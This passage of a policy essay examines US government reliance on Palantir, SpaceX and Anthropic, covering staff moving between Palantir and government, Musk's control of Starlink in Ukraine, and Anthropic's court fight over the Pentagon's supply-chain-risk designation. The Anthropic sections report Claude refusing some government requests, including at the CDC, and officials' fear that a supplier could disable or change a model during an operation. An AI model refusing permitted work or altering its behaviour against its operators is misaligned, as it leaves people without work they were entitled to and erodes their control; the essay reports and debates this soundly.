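Some of the people who shape demand for Palantir's software have had a financial interest in the company. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that Stephen Miller, the White House adviser behind much of Trump's immigration policy, reported between $100,001 and $250,000 of Palantir shares in a 2025 disclosure. The conflict-of-interest law that applied to Musk at DOGE also applies to Miller, but it covers specific matters, such as the award of a contract, and generally not broad policy. Miller could therefore push for more deportations, which increase ICE's need for tracking software, without breaking the law. There is no public evidence that he took part in a decision on a Palantir contract.

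People also move between the company and the government. Gregory Barbaccia, who became the federal government's chief information officer in 2025, spent about a decade at Palantir. Clark Minor, who took the same post at the health department that year, had also worked at Palantir for many years. Jacob Helberg went from advising Karp to a senior job at the State Department, and Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, became an Army reserve officer. In the other direction, Mike Gallagher, who had chaired a committee on China in Congress, left in 2024 and now runs Palantir's defence business. Michael Obadal, a former executive at another company, Anduril, also joined the government, as under secretary of the Army.

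Governments need people who understand software, and many of those people work at companies that sell it. A rule against hiring them would leave agencies less able to judge what they buy. But hiring them carries a risk even without bribery. A former Palantir engineer may sincerely believe that Palantir's product is the best because it is the one he knows, and he may never examine the alternatives closely.

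The most contested move is still pending. On 9 November 2026 Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, Palantir's chief information security officer, to lead the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects federal networks and helps defend power grids, water systems and elections. The agency has had no confirmed director since January 2025 and has lost about a third of its staff, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). LoSapio joined Palantir in 2013 as a systems engineer and ran its network security for seven years before taking his current post (The Vanguard USA, *Trump Taps Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio to Lead CISA*).

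He looks technically well qualified. CyberScoop's *CISA director pick already drawing concern from Hill Dems over Palantir connection* quotes a security executive who has worked with him as saying that he defends "one of the most targeted organizations on the planet". Senator Maggie Hassan and Representative Bennie Thompson, the Democrats in line to chair the homeland security committees in 2027, objected to his employer's work for ICE. Hassan also doubted that he would be independent enough.

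A more concrete problem got less attention. In September 2026 CISA placed a $32.1 million software order with Palantir under the department's new agreement. LoSapio would therefore take over an agency that had just become a customer of his old company and that would decide whether to buy more. Selling his shares and staying out of those decisions would deal with the legal conflict, but someone else would then have to decide on a contract involving the director's former colleagues.

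LoSapio's hearing on 19 November lasted less than an hour, and he shared it with other nominees. He said he didn't consider the events at the Capitol on 6 January 2021 an "attack", and repeated this when Senator Richard Blumenthal pressed him. Blumenthal said LoSapio had disqualified himself by showing a lack of independence from the White House, according to CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing*. DiMolfetta (2026) reported the same day in *Wyden, Tillis plan holds on Trump’s CISA nominee after Jan. 6 remarks* that Wyden and a Republican, Thom Tillis, planned to place holds on the nomination. A hold can't defeat a nominee, but it uses up floor time, and the outgoing Senate has very little left. If the Senate doesn't confirm him before the session ends in early January, Trump may have to nominate him again, this time to a Senate that Democrats will control.

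## SpaceX, Starlink and reliance on one supplier

An agency that fell out with Palantir would have months or years to move its records, but a dispute with SpaceX could leave the government without its only regular way of sending astronauts to the space station. Elon Musk threatened to cut off that access in June 2025. SpaceX, which Musk founded in 2002, builds and flies the Falcon rockets and the Dragon capsule. It also runs Starlink, a network of thousands of satellites that provides internet access across most of the world.

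The owner of a company like SpaceX can have political weight without holding a government post. SpaceX mostly keeps its rockets and satellites and sells flights and connections, so it can still decide where a connection works after a government has bought it. A truck manufacturer has no such control over where an army drives the trucks it has bought. If no rival could step in quickly, officials have to consider how the owner will react before they decide anything that affects him, even when he has asked for nothing. This is de facto power rather than state capture, because no rule has changed, but the owner can later use it to influence the rules.

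### What the government buys, and who else could supply it

SpaceX made 170 launches in 2025, according to the prospectus for its share offering, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Excluding tests of its new Starship rocket, the company accounted for roughly 85 to 95 percent of American orbital launches, depending on whether one counts the small rockets that Rocket Lab, a US company, flies from New Zealand. The government is less dependent on SpaceX than these figures suggest, because most of the flights carried the company's own Starlink satellites.

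In 2025 SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the US government's main national security launch programme, and all five US crew and cargo missions to the International Space Station. One of the five carried a cargo ship from Northrop Grumman, NASA's second cargo supplier. Northrop had no rocket of its own ready, so it bought a launch on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

| Work | SpaceX | Competing suppliers |
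|---|---|---|
| National security launches, ordered 2025–2029 | $5.9 billion for 28 missions | United Launch Alliance, $5.4 billion for 19; Blue Origin, $2.4 billion for 7 |
| Crews for the space station | about $4.9 billion for up to 14 missions | Boeing, $4.2 billion at the original award in 2014 |
| Moon landers | about $4 billion | Blue Origin, $3.4 billion |
| Spy satellite network | $1.8 billion, according to Reuters | None disclosed on this scale |

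The launch amounts are the Space Force's estimates from April 2025, and the other amounts are contract totals that run over many years.

About a fifth of SpaceX's 2025 revenue of $18.7 billion came from US federal agencies. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026) points out that the $18.7 billion includes revenue from Musk's AI company and social network, which he has since merged into SpaceX, so the federal share was probably higher for the space business alone. Without the AI division's $3.2 billion, that share would be at most about 24 percent. Palantir gets a much larger share of its revenue from the government, so SpaceX depends less on federal money than Palantir does, although the government would find SpaceX harder to replace.

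United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, flies the Vulcan rocket, which the Space Force certified in March 2025. Vulcan has had a slow start, and the Space Force moved several GPS satellites from it to Falcon 9. In February 2026, the Space Force paused national security flights on Vulcan after a booster problem. Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, first reached orbit with its New Glenn rocket in January 2025, but it won its seven missions before New Glenn was certified to fly them.

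The backup for crews is in worse shape. Boeing's Starliner capsule had thruster failures and helium leaks on its first crewed flight in June 2024, and NASA brought the two astronauts home on a SpaceX Dragon the following March. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's firm order from six flights to four and decided the next one would carry only cargo. NASA's own capsule, Orion, is designed for Moon missions and costs far too much for routine trips to the space station.

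The government also has to compete with SpaceX for room on the company's rockets. SpaceX told investors that, to meet its goals for computing in orbit, it may put its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts. That wouldn't break any existing contract, but the government would be requesting flights that SpaceX could use more profitably itself.

### Who decides where Starlink works in Ukraine

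Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022, Ukraine's digital minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink, and Musk replied within hours that the service was on. Ukrainian units soon relied on it to talk to each other and to direct drones and artillery. SpaceX donated some of the terminals and part of the service, while the American and Polish governments, among others, paid for much of the rest.

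The first disputed episode concerns Crimea, which Russia has occupied since 2014. In September 2022 Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, but the drones lost their connection. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had secretly told engineers to switch off Starlink coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered the area, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because SpaceX would have become complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then said he had misunderstood, and that the Ukrainians had wrongly believed the coverage reached Crimea.

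The evidence therefore better supports the version in which Musk refused to switch the service on, which is easier to defend. American sanctions restricted business in Crimea, and a company has no general duty to help with an attack. Musk also said he would have switched the service on if the US president had ordered it. But he had been talking to Russia's ambassador, feared a nuclear response, and made the decision himself. Elected governments normally make such judgements about escalation.

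Reuters reported the second episode in July 2025. According to three people familiar with the order, Musk had a senior engineer cut service in areas including Kherson in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. At least a hundred terminals lost service, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate but didn't say which parts. If it's right, the order was more serious than the Crimean refusal, because it cut coverage that soldiers were already relying on. But the sources are anonymous, and outages near the front had another explanation at the time. SpaceX limited coverage by area to keep Russian troops from using it, and the front was moving quickly. Ukraine still took Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November 2022.

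Control has since become more formal. In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract with SpaceX for service in Ukraine, which Bloomberg later valued at $23 million. It also bought access to Starshield, SpaceX's separate service for government users. Officials could then negotiate terms of use instead of relying on Musk's goodwill. This moved part of the control over Ukraine's service from Musk to US officials, but Ukraine still depended on decisions made by Americans. In February 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal. Musk said this was false.

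Ukraine gained some control over Starlink access in February 2026. Russian forces had been using smuggled terminals, including on attack drones, so SpaceX and the Ukrainian defence ministry introduced a list of approved terminals and blocked the others. Kyiv now helps decide which terminals are on the list, but SpaceX still operates the network. Dependence on Starlink is a problem even when nobody intends harm. In July 2025, a software failure took the network down worldwide, including at the front, for about two and a half hours.

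### The quarrel of June 2025

A week after Musk left his government post, he and Trump fell out over the president's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump posted that the easiest way to save billions was to end Musk's government subsidies and contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring the Dragon capsule immediately. A Dragon was then docked at the space station to bring part of its crew home. Musk withdrew the threat that evening, after a stranger on X advised both men to calm down.

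Either side would have hurt itself by carrying out its threat. The government had the legal power to end most of the contracts, but NASA would then have depended on Russia's Soyuz to reach the station, and the Pentagon would have waited for rockets that rarely flew. Musk could have grounded Dragon, but only by breaking a contract worth billions. SpaceX also depends on federal approvals. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses its launches, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses its satellites, and many SpaceX engineers need security clearances.

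The timing favoured Musk, because NASA would have felt the loss of Dragon within months, when the next crew was due, while the damage to SpaceX would have built up over years. In the long run Washington probably has the advantage, because it can pay for competitors. The Washington Post reported that NASA and Pentagon officials were soon urging other companies to develop their rockets and capsules faster.

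The administration checked whether it could carry out Trump's threat. Days after the quarrel, a senior official at the General Services Administration asked the Pentagon, NASA and other agencies for lists of their SpaceX contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had concluded they couldn't eliminate most of the contracts because the work was critical to defence and to NASA. The government hasn't published the review, so outsiders can't tell which contracts it could have dropped. Later that month, Trump said he wanted Musk's companies to thrive.

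Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) observes that SpaceX could lose federal work if the relationship breaks down, but that customers abroad may stay away if they think it is too close to the US government. SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that its contracts and the rules it works under may depend on which party controls the presidency and Congress. Prospectuses list even unlikely risks, but this one had already come close to happening.

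### One company for rockets, a social network and AI

In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, Musk's AI company, which had bought X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025. In the combined accounts for 2025, Starlink's division made an operating profit of $4.4 billion and the AI division lost $6.4 billion. A satellite business that armies depend on is therefore helping to pay for the Grok AI models, which SpaceX also sells to governments. Anthropic, a rival AI developer, has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

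The merger also makes it harder to keep a dispute with one Musk business from affecting another. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze Starlink's money in the country because X had disobeyed its orders. SpaceX didn't own X then and complained, with some reason, that it was being punished for another company's conduct. That objection would be much weaker today. The opposite risk is that a government thinking of fining X or restricting Grok has to consider that the same owner provides its rural internet or its army's communications. No public evidence shows that Musk has used this dependence to threaten a government.

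SpaceX's shares now trade on Nasdaq. The company planned to sell about 556 million of them at $135 each to raise $75 billion. Musk held 85.1 percent of the votes before the offering, and SpaceX expected him to hold about 82.4 percent after it. Most of his votes come from a class of shares that carries extra votes and also elects a majority of the board. According to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, firing him without his support is nearly impossible. In Julie Cohen's terms, SpaceX's corporate choices are still Musk's personal choices. The listing does, however, force the company to publish accounts, which is how the share of its revenue that comes from the government first became public.

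SpaceX is also likely to be important to Golden Dome, the missile-defence system that Trump announced in 2025. In April of that year Reuters reported that SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril were leading contenders for parts of it. According to the report, SpaceX had proposed several hundred satellites or more to detect and track missiles, and suggested that the government could subscribe to the system rather than own it. Musk said the report wasn't true. In October the Wall Street Journal reported that SpaceX was expected to receive $2 billion to build satellites that track missiles and aircraft.

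A subscription would probably get the satellites into orbit sooner, and the government wouldn't have to pay to develop them. But after the arguments about Crimea and Kherson, it is hard to see why the Pentagon would accept a subscription for missile warning unless the contract gave its own officers control of the satellites.

### Permission for a million satellites

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would work as data centres in orbit, a project it calls Starmind. The satellites would run on near-constant sunlight and radiate their heat into space, and the company hopes this will eventually be cheaper than building on the ground. In a public notice, the FCC (2026) set a deadline of 6 March for objections.

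Amazon, which is building its own satellite internet network, opposed SpaceX's plan for 1 million satellites. It said the plan was undeveloped and that deployment would take more than 220 years, according to Crisolago in *Amazon tried to kill Musk’s plan for 1 million AI satellites*. It also complained that every other operator in low orbit would have to plan around satellites that might never exist. Amazon has an obvious interest in slowing SpaceX down, but the last complaint is sound, because a licence can restrict competitors before its holder has launched anything.

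The FCC approved the application on 25 November 2026. *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan* (IBTimes UK, 2026) lists the deadlines: SpaceX must have its first satellite working by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and all one million by 2040, or the authorisation fails. The FCC found that the company's plan for avoiding debris met its rules below 600 kilometres, but SpaceX must file a final plan before it launches anything higher.

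The deadlines are very ambitious. Starlink, the largest satellite network ever built, has just over 11,000 satellites. SpaceX expects one Starship to carry up to 60 of its next Starlink satellites. If the data-centre satellites were the same size, a million of them would need almost 17,000 launches, which would take nearly a century at the 2025 rate. The plan therefore depends on Starship flying several times a day, but by June 2026 the rocket had not yet delivered a working payload to orbit.

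The authorisation doesn't itself show improper favour, since an agency may approve an application from a president's ally because it meets the rules. In January 2026 the FCC had allowed 7,500 more Starlink satellites but deferred a decision on the rest of SpaceX's request, so the company doesn't get everything it asks for. Mathur reports in *Data centres in space?* that the agency is still reviewing other companies' proposals for orbital data centres.

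FCC chairman Brendan Carr's conduct gives more reason for suspicion. In March, while SpaceX's application was pending, he publicly told Amazon to worry about its own launch delays. Jalopnik's *FCC Chairman Defends SpaceX By Cyberbullying Amazon* calls this highly unusual and notes that SpaceX had used the same comment process against a rival the year before. Carr had supported SpaceX long before Trump made him chairman, so he may simply believe in the company. Either way, other companies now have a reason not to object to SpaceX's next application.

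Environmental groups make a separate complaint. *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (Conley, 2026) quotes lawyers who say federal law required the FCC to review the risks to the atmosphere and the night sky, and that it didn't. The FCC has exempted most satellite licences from such reviews since the 1980s, so it treated SpaceX like most other applicants. It's doubtful that an exemption from that era makes sense for a million satellites. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026), the American Astronomical Society objects that the licence relies on SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation and doesn't formally require it to.

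The FCC's decisions on the remaining applications will be a fairer test of favouritism. If it holds Musk's competitors to stricter conditions, or makes them wait much longer without a technical reason, the case for improper favour will be much stronger.

### What the government got from SpaceX

The government became dependent on SpaceX mostly because the company's launches were better and cheaper than any others it could buy. SpaceX cites a NASA paper that puts the first Falcon 9 at about $2,700 per kilogram to low orbit, against a historical average of $18,500. Those prices assume a full load, and government missions cost much more because they need extra security, testing and sometimes a bigger rocket. But the saving is still large. NASA estimated in 2011 that developing Falcon 9 in the traditional way would have cost it nearly $4 billion, whereas SpaceX had spent about $300 million.

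The dependence on SpaceX that worries people today replaced an older dependence on a more expensive monopoly and, for some missions, on Russia. After the last space shuttle flight in 2011, the United States couldn't launch its own astronauts for nine years, and NASA bought seats from Russia at prices that reached about $90 million each. In 2019 NASA's inspector general estimated that a seat on SpaceX's Dragon would cost $55 million. United Launch Alliance had almost all national security launches from 2006, and one of its two main rockets used a Russian engine. SpaceX sued the Air Force in 2014 for the right to compete for those launches.

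In 2022, no other supplier could offer Ukraine a network comparable to Starlink. A Ukrainian officer would presumably have preferred using Starlink, even with an unpredictable owner, to going without it.

This is a strong defence of buying from SpaceX, but it does less to explain why the contracts left so much to the owner's discretion. A government can buy cheap launches and still specify in a contract who decides where a wartime service works. The Pentagon did this with Starlink more than a year after Ukraine's army had come to rely on it.

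### Backups

The Space Force already pays to keep other launch companies in business. By its April 2025 estimates, a mission costs about $211 million with SpaceX, $284 million with United Launch Alliance (ULA) and $343 million with Blue Origin. If SpaceX flew the other two companies' 26 missions at its own average price, the government would save about $2.3 billion. The missions differ, so this is a very rough estimate of what it costs to keep alternatives to SpaceX. That seems a reasonable price for a country that relies on these rockets to launch its spy satellites. But the alternatives are a useful backup only if they fly, and each GPS satellite moved from ULA's Vulcan to SpaceX's Falcon 9 gives Vulcan less practice, even if the move makes sense at the time.

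A second satellite network takes even longer to build. Amazon's network has more than 400 satellites in orbit, and Amazon has bought some of its launches from SpaceX.

If the Pentagon owns the satellites and its officers run them, a founder can't switch them off during a battle. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, has been buying such a network from several manufacturers. In 2025, the administration proposed stopping work on a later batch of the agency's communications satellites and considered MILNET, a network of more than 480 satellites that SpaceX would build and run under military supervision. Senators from both parties questioned the change. Satellites in low orbit last only about five years, so if the Pentagon depends on one company to build and launch replacements, it will soon have to negotiate with that company again.

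European governments have the most reason to want an alternative to Starlink, since they control neither SpaceX nor the government that regulates it. The European Union is paying most of the €10.6 billion cost of IRIS², a planned network of about 290 satellites, and private companies are paying the rest. The network won't offer full service until around 2030 at the earliest. Until then the main European option is OneWeb, which belongs to the French company Eutelsat and has about 650 satellites. In spring 2025, when Europeans feared that the US government might cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, Ukraine had about 50,000 Starlink terminals and fewer than a thousand from Eutelsat. Eutelsat's chief executive said at the time that her company couldn't replace all of Starlink's capacity in the country. Eutelsat could keep some critical connections working, which are the ones an army would want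 first if it lost its main network.

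## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic wrote its limits on military use of its Claude models into its terms from the start, whereas Elon Musk was deciding where Starlink worked in Ukraine before any contract settled who should decide. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. The American Institute for Economic Research complains that Zingales overlooks government control of corporations, and that complaint fits this case better than his own theory does.

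### Claude in classified systems

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Late that year, Anthropic partnered with Palantir to offer it on Amazon's secure cloud (Wei and Shu, 2026, *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*). By July 2025, the Pentagon had signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin sets out facts that neither side disputed. The Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and it knew about the limits. Anthropic's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited the two uses later in dispute.

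Anthropic could enforce these limits only through the contract. Once it delivers Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, it can't read the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. A newer version is a separate model, which the government and its cloud providers test before use. Anthropic therefore had much less control over Claude than SpaceX has over Starlink, and it might never have learned of a breach.

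### Two uses and a deadline

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He said Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. Better models could remove the first objection but would make the second, which is mainly about the law, more pressing.

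The emails were polite, but the dispute was becoming public.

- On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause.
- An Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation while talking to a software vendor. Media reports that Anthropic put before the appeals court identified it as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. The record in Lin's court doesn't show what the executive had actually asked.
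- On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. Otherwise he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.
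- On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two separate laws.

Judge Lin thought Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was essential and the other that it was a danger. I'm less sure, since a country can depend on a supplier it distrusts. It is harder to explain why Michael emailed Amodei on 4 March that they were "very close" to an agreement, two days after writing a four-page memo in which he called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat.

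### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 27 February. The parts of the contract it published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, which it says also covers personal data bought from commercial brokers. It said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software and keep staff with security clearances involved.

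In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety arrangements as "safety theater". OpenAI had just taken his customer, but his criticism is fair when applied to the weapons clause, which follows Pentagon policy, so the Pentagon can loosen the limit by changing the policy. The surveillance clause looks closer to what Anthropic wanted. If OpenAI describes it accurately, it is less likely that the Pentagon found such a limit unacceptable. The Pentagon may have objected more to who would interpret the limit, or to Amodei's public criticism.

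xAI had accepted the lawful-use standard before the deadline. In April The Information reported that Google had too, with wording that discouraged both uses but gave Google no veto over lawful operations. So Anthropic's refusal didn't leave the Pentagon without AI, and Hegseth had told Amodei as much when he said that other vendors had never raised such concerns.

### Claude in the Iran war

Hours after Trump's order, the United States struck Iran, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) cites this report and later ones by CBS, NBC and the Washington Post. According to these reports, Claude was the main AI tool at US Central Command. Officers used it through Palantir's Maven system to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, but Alex Karp said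 publicly on 12 March that Palantir was still using Claude.

Trump had allowed six months for removing Claude, so the military wasn't defying him. Abiri says Claude was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. ICE depends on Palantir in a similar way, though the Pentagon's dependence appears milder because it expected to finish removing Claude in 180 days.

The wartime use also casts doubt on the official reason for the designation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. If officials thought this likely, using Claude to identify targets would have been reckless. They may reasonably have judged the short-term risk acceptable, but that would make the urgency of the designation harder to defend.

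The Pentagon's dependence on Claude gave Anthropic little power. The company couldn't withdraw a model it had already delivered, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic's limits also allowed Claude to be used in targeting as long as a human made the decision.

### Two designations and two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. The laws define a supply-chain risk similarly, but a one-word difference between the definitions is important.

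| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere with the product | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| First ruling | 26 March: Lin suspended the orders | 8 April: the court left the designation in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: unlawful | 25 September: lawful, by two votes to one |

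By the time Lin gave her main ruling, the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models. It had also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted the company. Lin concluded that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them. She relied heavily on their statements, such as Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance". She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first. National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* reports that the government admitted Hegseth's ban on contractors' other dealings with Anthropic had no basis in statute.

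Lin cancelled the designation and made her injunction permanent. She didn't require anyone to buy Claude, and she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The appeals court was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Its September opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), depends on the second law's definition of risk, which includes the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic does this openly when it trains Claude to refuse tasks. He had no reason to doubt its "noble intentions", as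 RedState quotes him, but motive is irrelevant under the law.

The majority relied mainly on evidence that Claude had refused some government requests, including at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply updates.

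Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the second law as requiring the same malicious intent as the first, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The majority has the stronger argument about the words "any person", but its reading of the law is very broad. Every frontier AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, so each one "manipulates" its product in this sense. The law still requires an agency to find that the exclusion is necessary and that milder measures aren't reasonably available, but this protects suppliers only if judges examine those findings closely. In its petition to the full court, Anthropic says the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit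 Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The two rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they conflict on why the Pentagon acted. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic's speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. I think Lin is right about the public orders of 27 February, because a dispute over a contract term doesn't explain a ban on unrelated business. The D.C. Circuit's account is more plausible for the narrower exclusion it reviewed, which covers the Pentagon's own systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day, and I find it hard to believe that anger at Anthropic shaped only one of them.

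### Where matters stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of early December 2026, the petition appears to be still pending.

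Until then, the second designation stands. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, and a contractor that uses Claude for Pentagon work risks breaching its contract. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Asked whether the Pentagon used Claude, he said it did not do so for war or supply-chain activities but did not rule out other uses, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

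Other parts of the government have been friendlier. In April news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. In June the administration put export controls on two newer Anthropic models because people might get around their safeguards, but it lifted the controls a few weeks later after agreeing on new protections with the company (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*). Michael has called Mythos a separate matter. The government could distrust Anthropic as a supplier for weapons and still want its help patching software, but wanting that help is hard to reconcile with calling the company hostile.

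### The case against supplier limits

Hegseth said the president and the American people should decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove Amodei. A rifle manufacturer doesn't choose which wars its rifles are used in. If every AI supplier set its own conditions, officers would also have to follow several companies' rules at once, and might discover during an operation that they weren't allowed to use a tool.

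Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic was offering flexibility, but a commander who has to call a supplier during an attack has good reason to look for another. Michael is less convincing when he says that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development. RedState, which is unsympathetic to the company, reports that they allow it.

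Wei and Shu put the concern more generally, arguing that the state should keep what they call "decision sovereignty", which includes control over when a model is updated, what it refuses to do and who approves an action. A supplier can weaken that control through ordinary business decisions, such as a new usage policy or an update that makes a model more cautious. They propose making AI models replaceable parts of state-owned software, so that the state can switch models without changing its own rules. The paper is conceptual and does not test the proposal. Still, a Pentagon with such a system could have ended Anthropic's contract quickly, without needing to declare the company a danger.

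A supplier might set a bad limit, such as forbidding the army to use its model to defend a particular ally, perhaps because the supplier's owner had business with the other side. If the limit were in the contract, the government would see it before signing and could buy from someone else, though it would lose some time and might get a worse model. If the supplier had no real competitor, or could cut off the service during a battle, the government would be in serious trouble. The case against supplier limits therefore applies much more strongly to Musk's decisions over Starlink than to Anthropic's terms. Claude was somewhere in between for a few months, because competitors were available but removing it took time.

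### The case for a right to refuse

The other argument is that a company may decline to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong, and that the public sometimes benefits when it does, as it could if the government's aims were bad. "All lawful uses" may not be a sufficient safeguard, because the executive branch's own lawyers decide first what is lawful. Their advice may be secret, and courts may take years to review it or never hear a case. The government took ten months to admit what DOGE staff had done with personal data at the Social Security Administration.

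Some mass surveillance may not even be illegal. Agencies can buy location records and similar data from commercial brokers, often without a warrant. The main practical limit used to be that nobody had enough analysts to go through it all. AI could remove that limit, and with it the analysts who might object or talk to a reporter. Automated weapons would similarly need fewer soldiers who could refuse an order. (Whether an AI system should itself refuse to help a coup is a separate question.)

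But one company's refusal is a weak check. OpenAI announced its deal the day after Amodei publicly refused. A company can also reverse its decision, and Anthropic now has public shareholders to satisfy. Abiri credits Anthropic for resisting but argues that the use of AI to choose bombing targets shouldn't depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". He also points out that the published "constitution" Anthropic uses to train Claude doesn't fully apply to its specialised models, including those for the military. He wants legislatures, treaties and the public to set the rules.

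I agree with him about who should decide in the end. But until Congress does, taking away a supplier's right to refuse mostly leaves the decision with the executive branch, which the limits were meant to restrain. A refusal can also be useful even when it fails. Without Anthropic's refusal, the public would probably know much less about what the Pentagon wanted permission to do.

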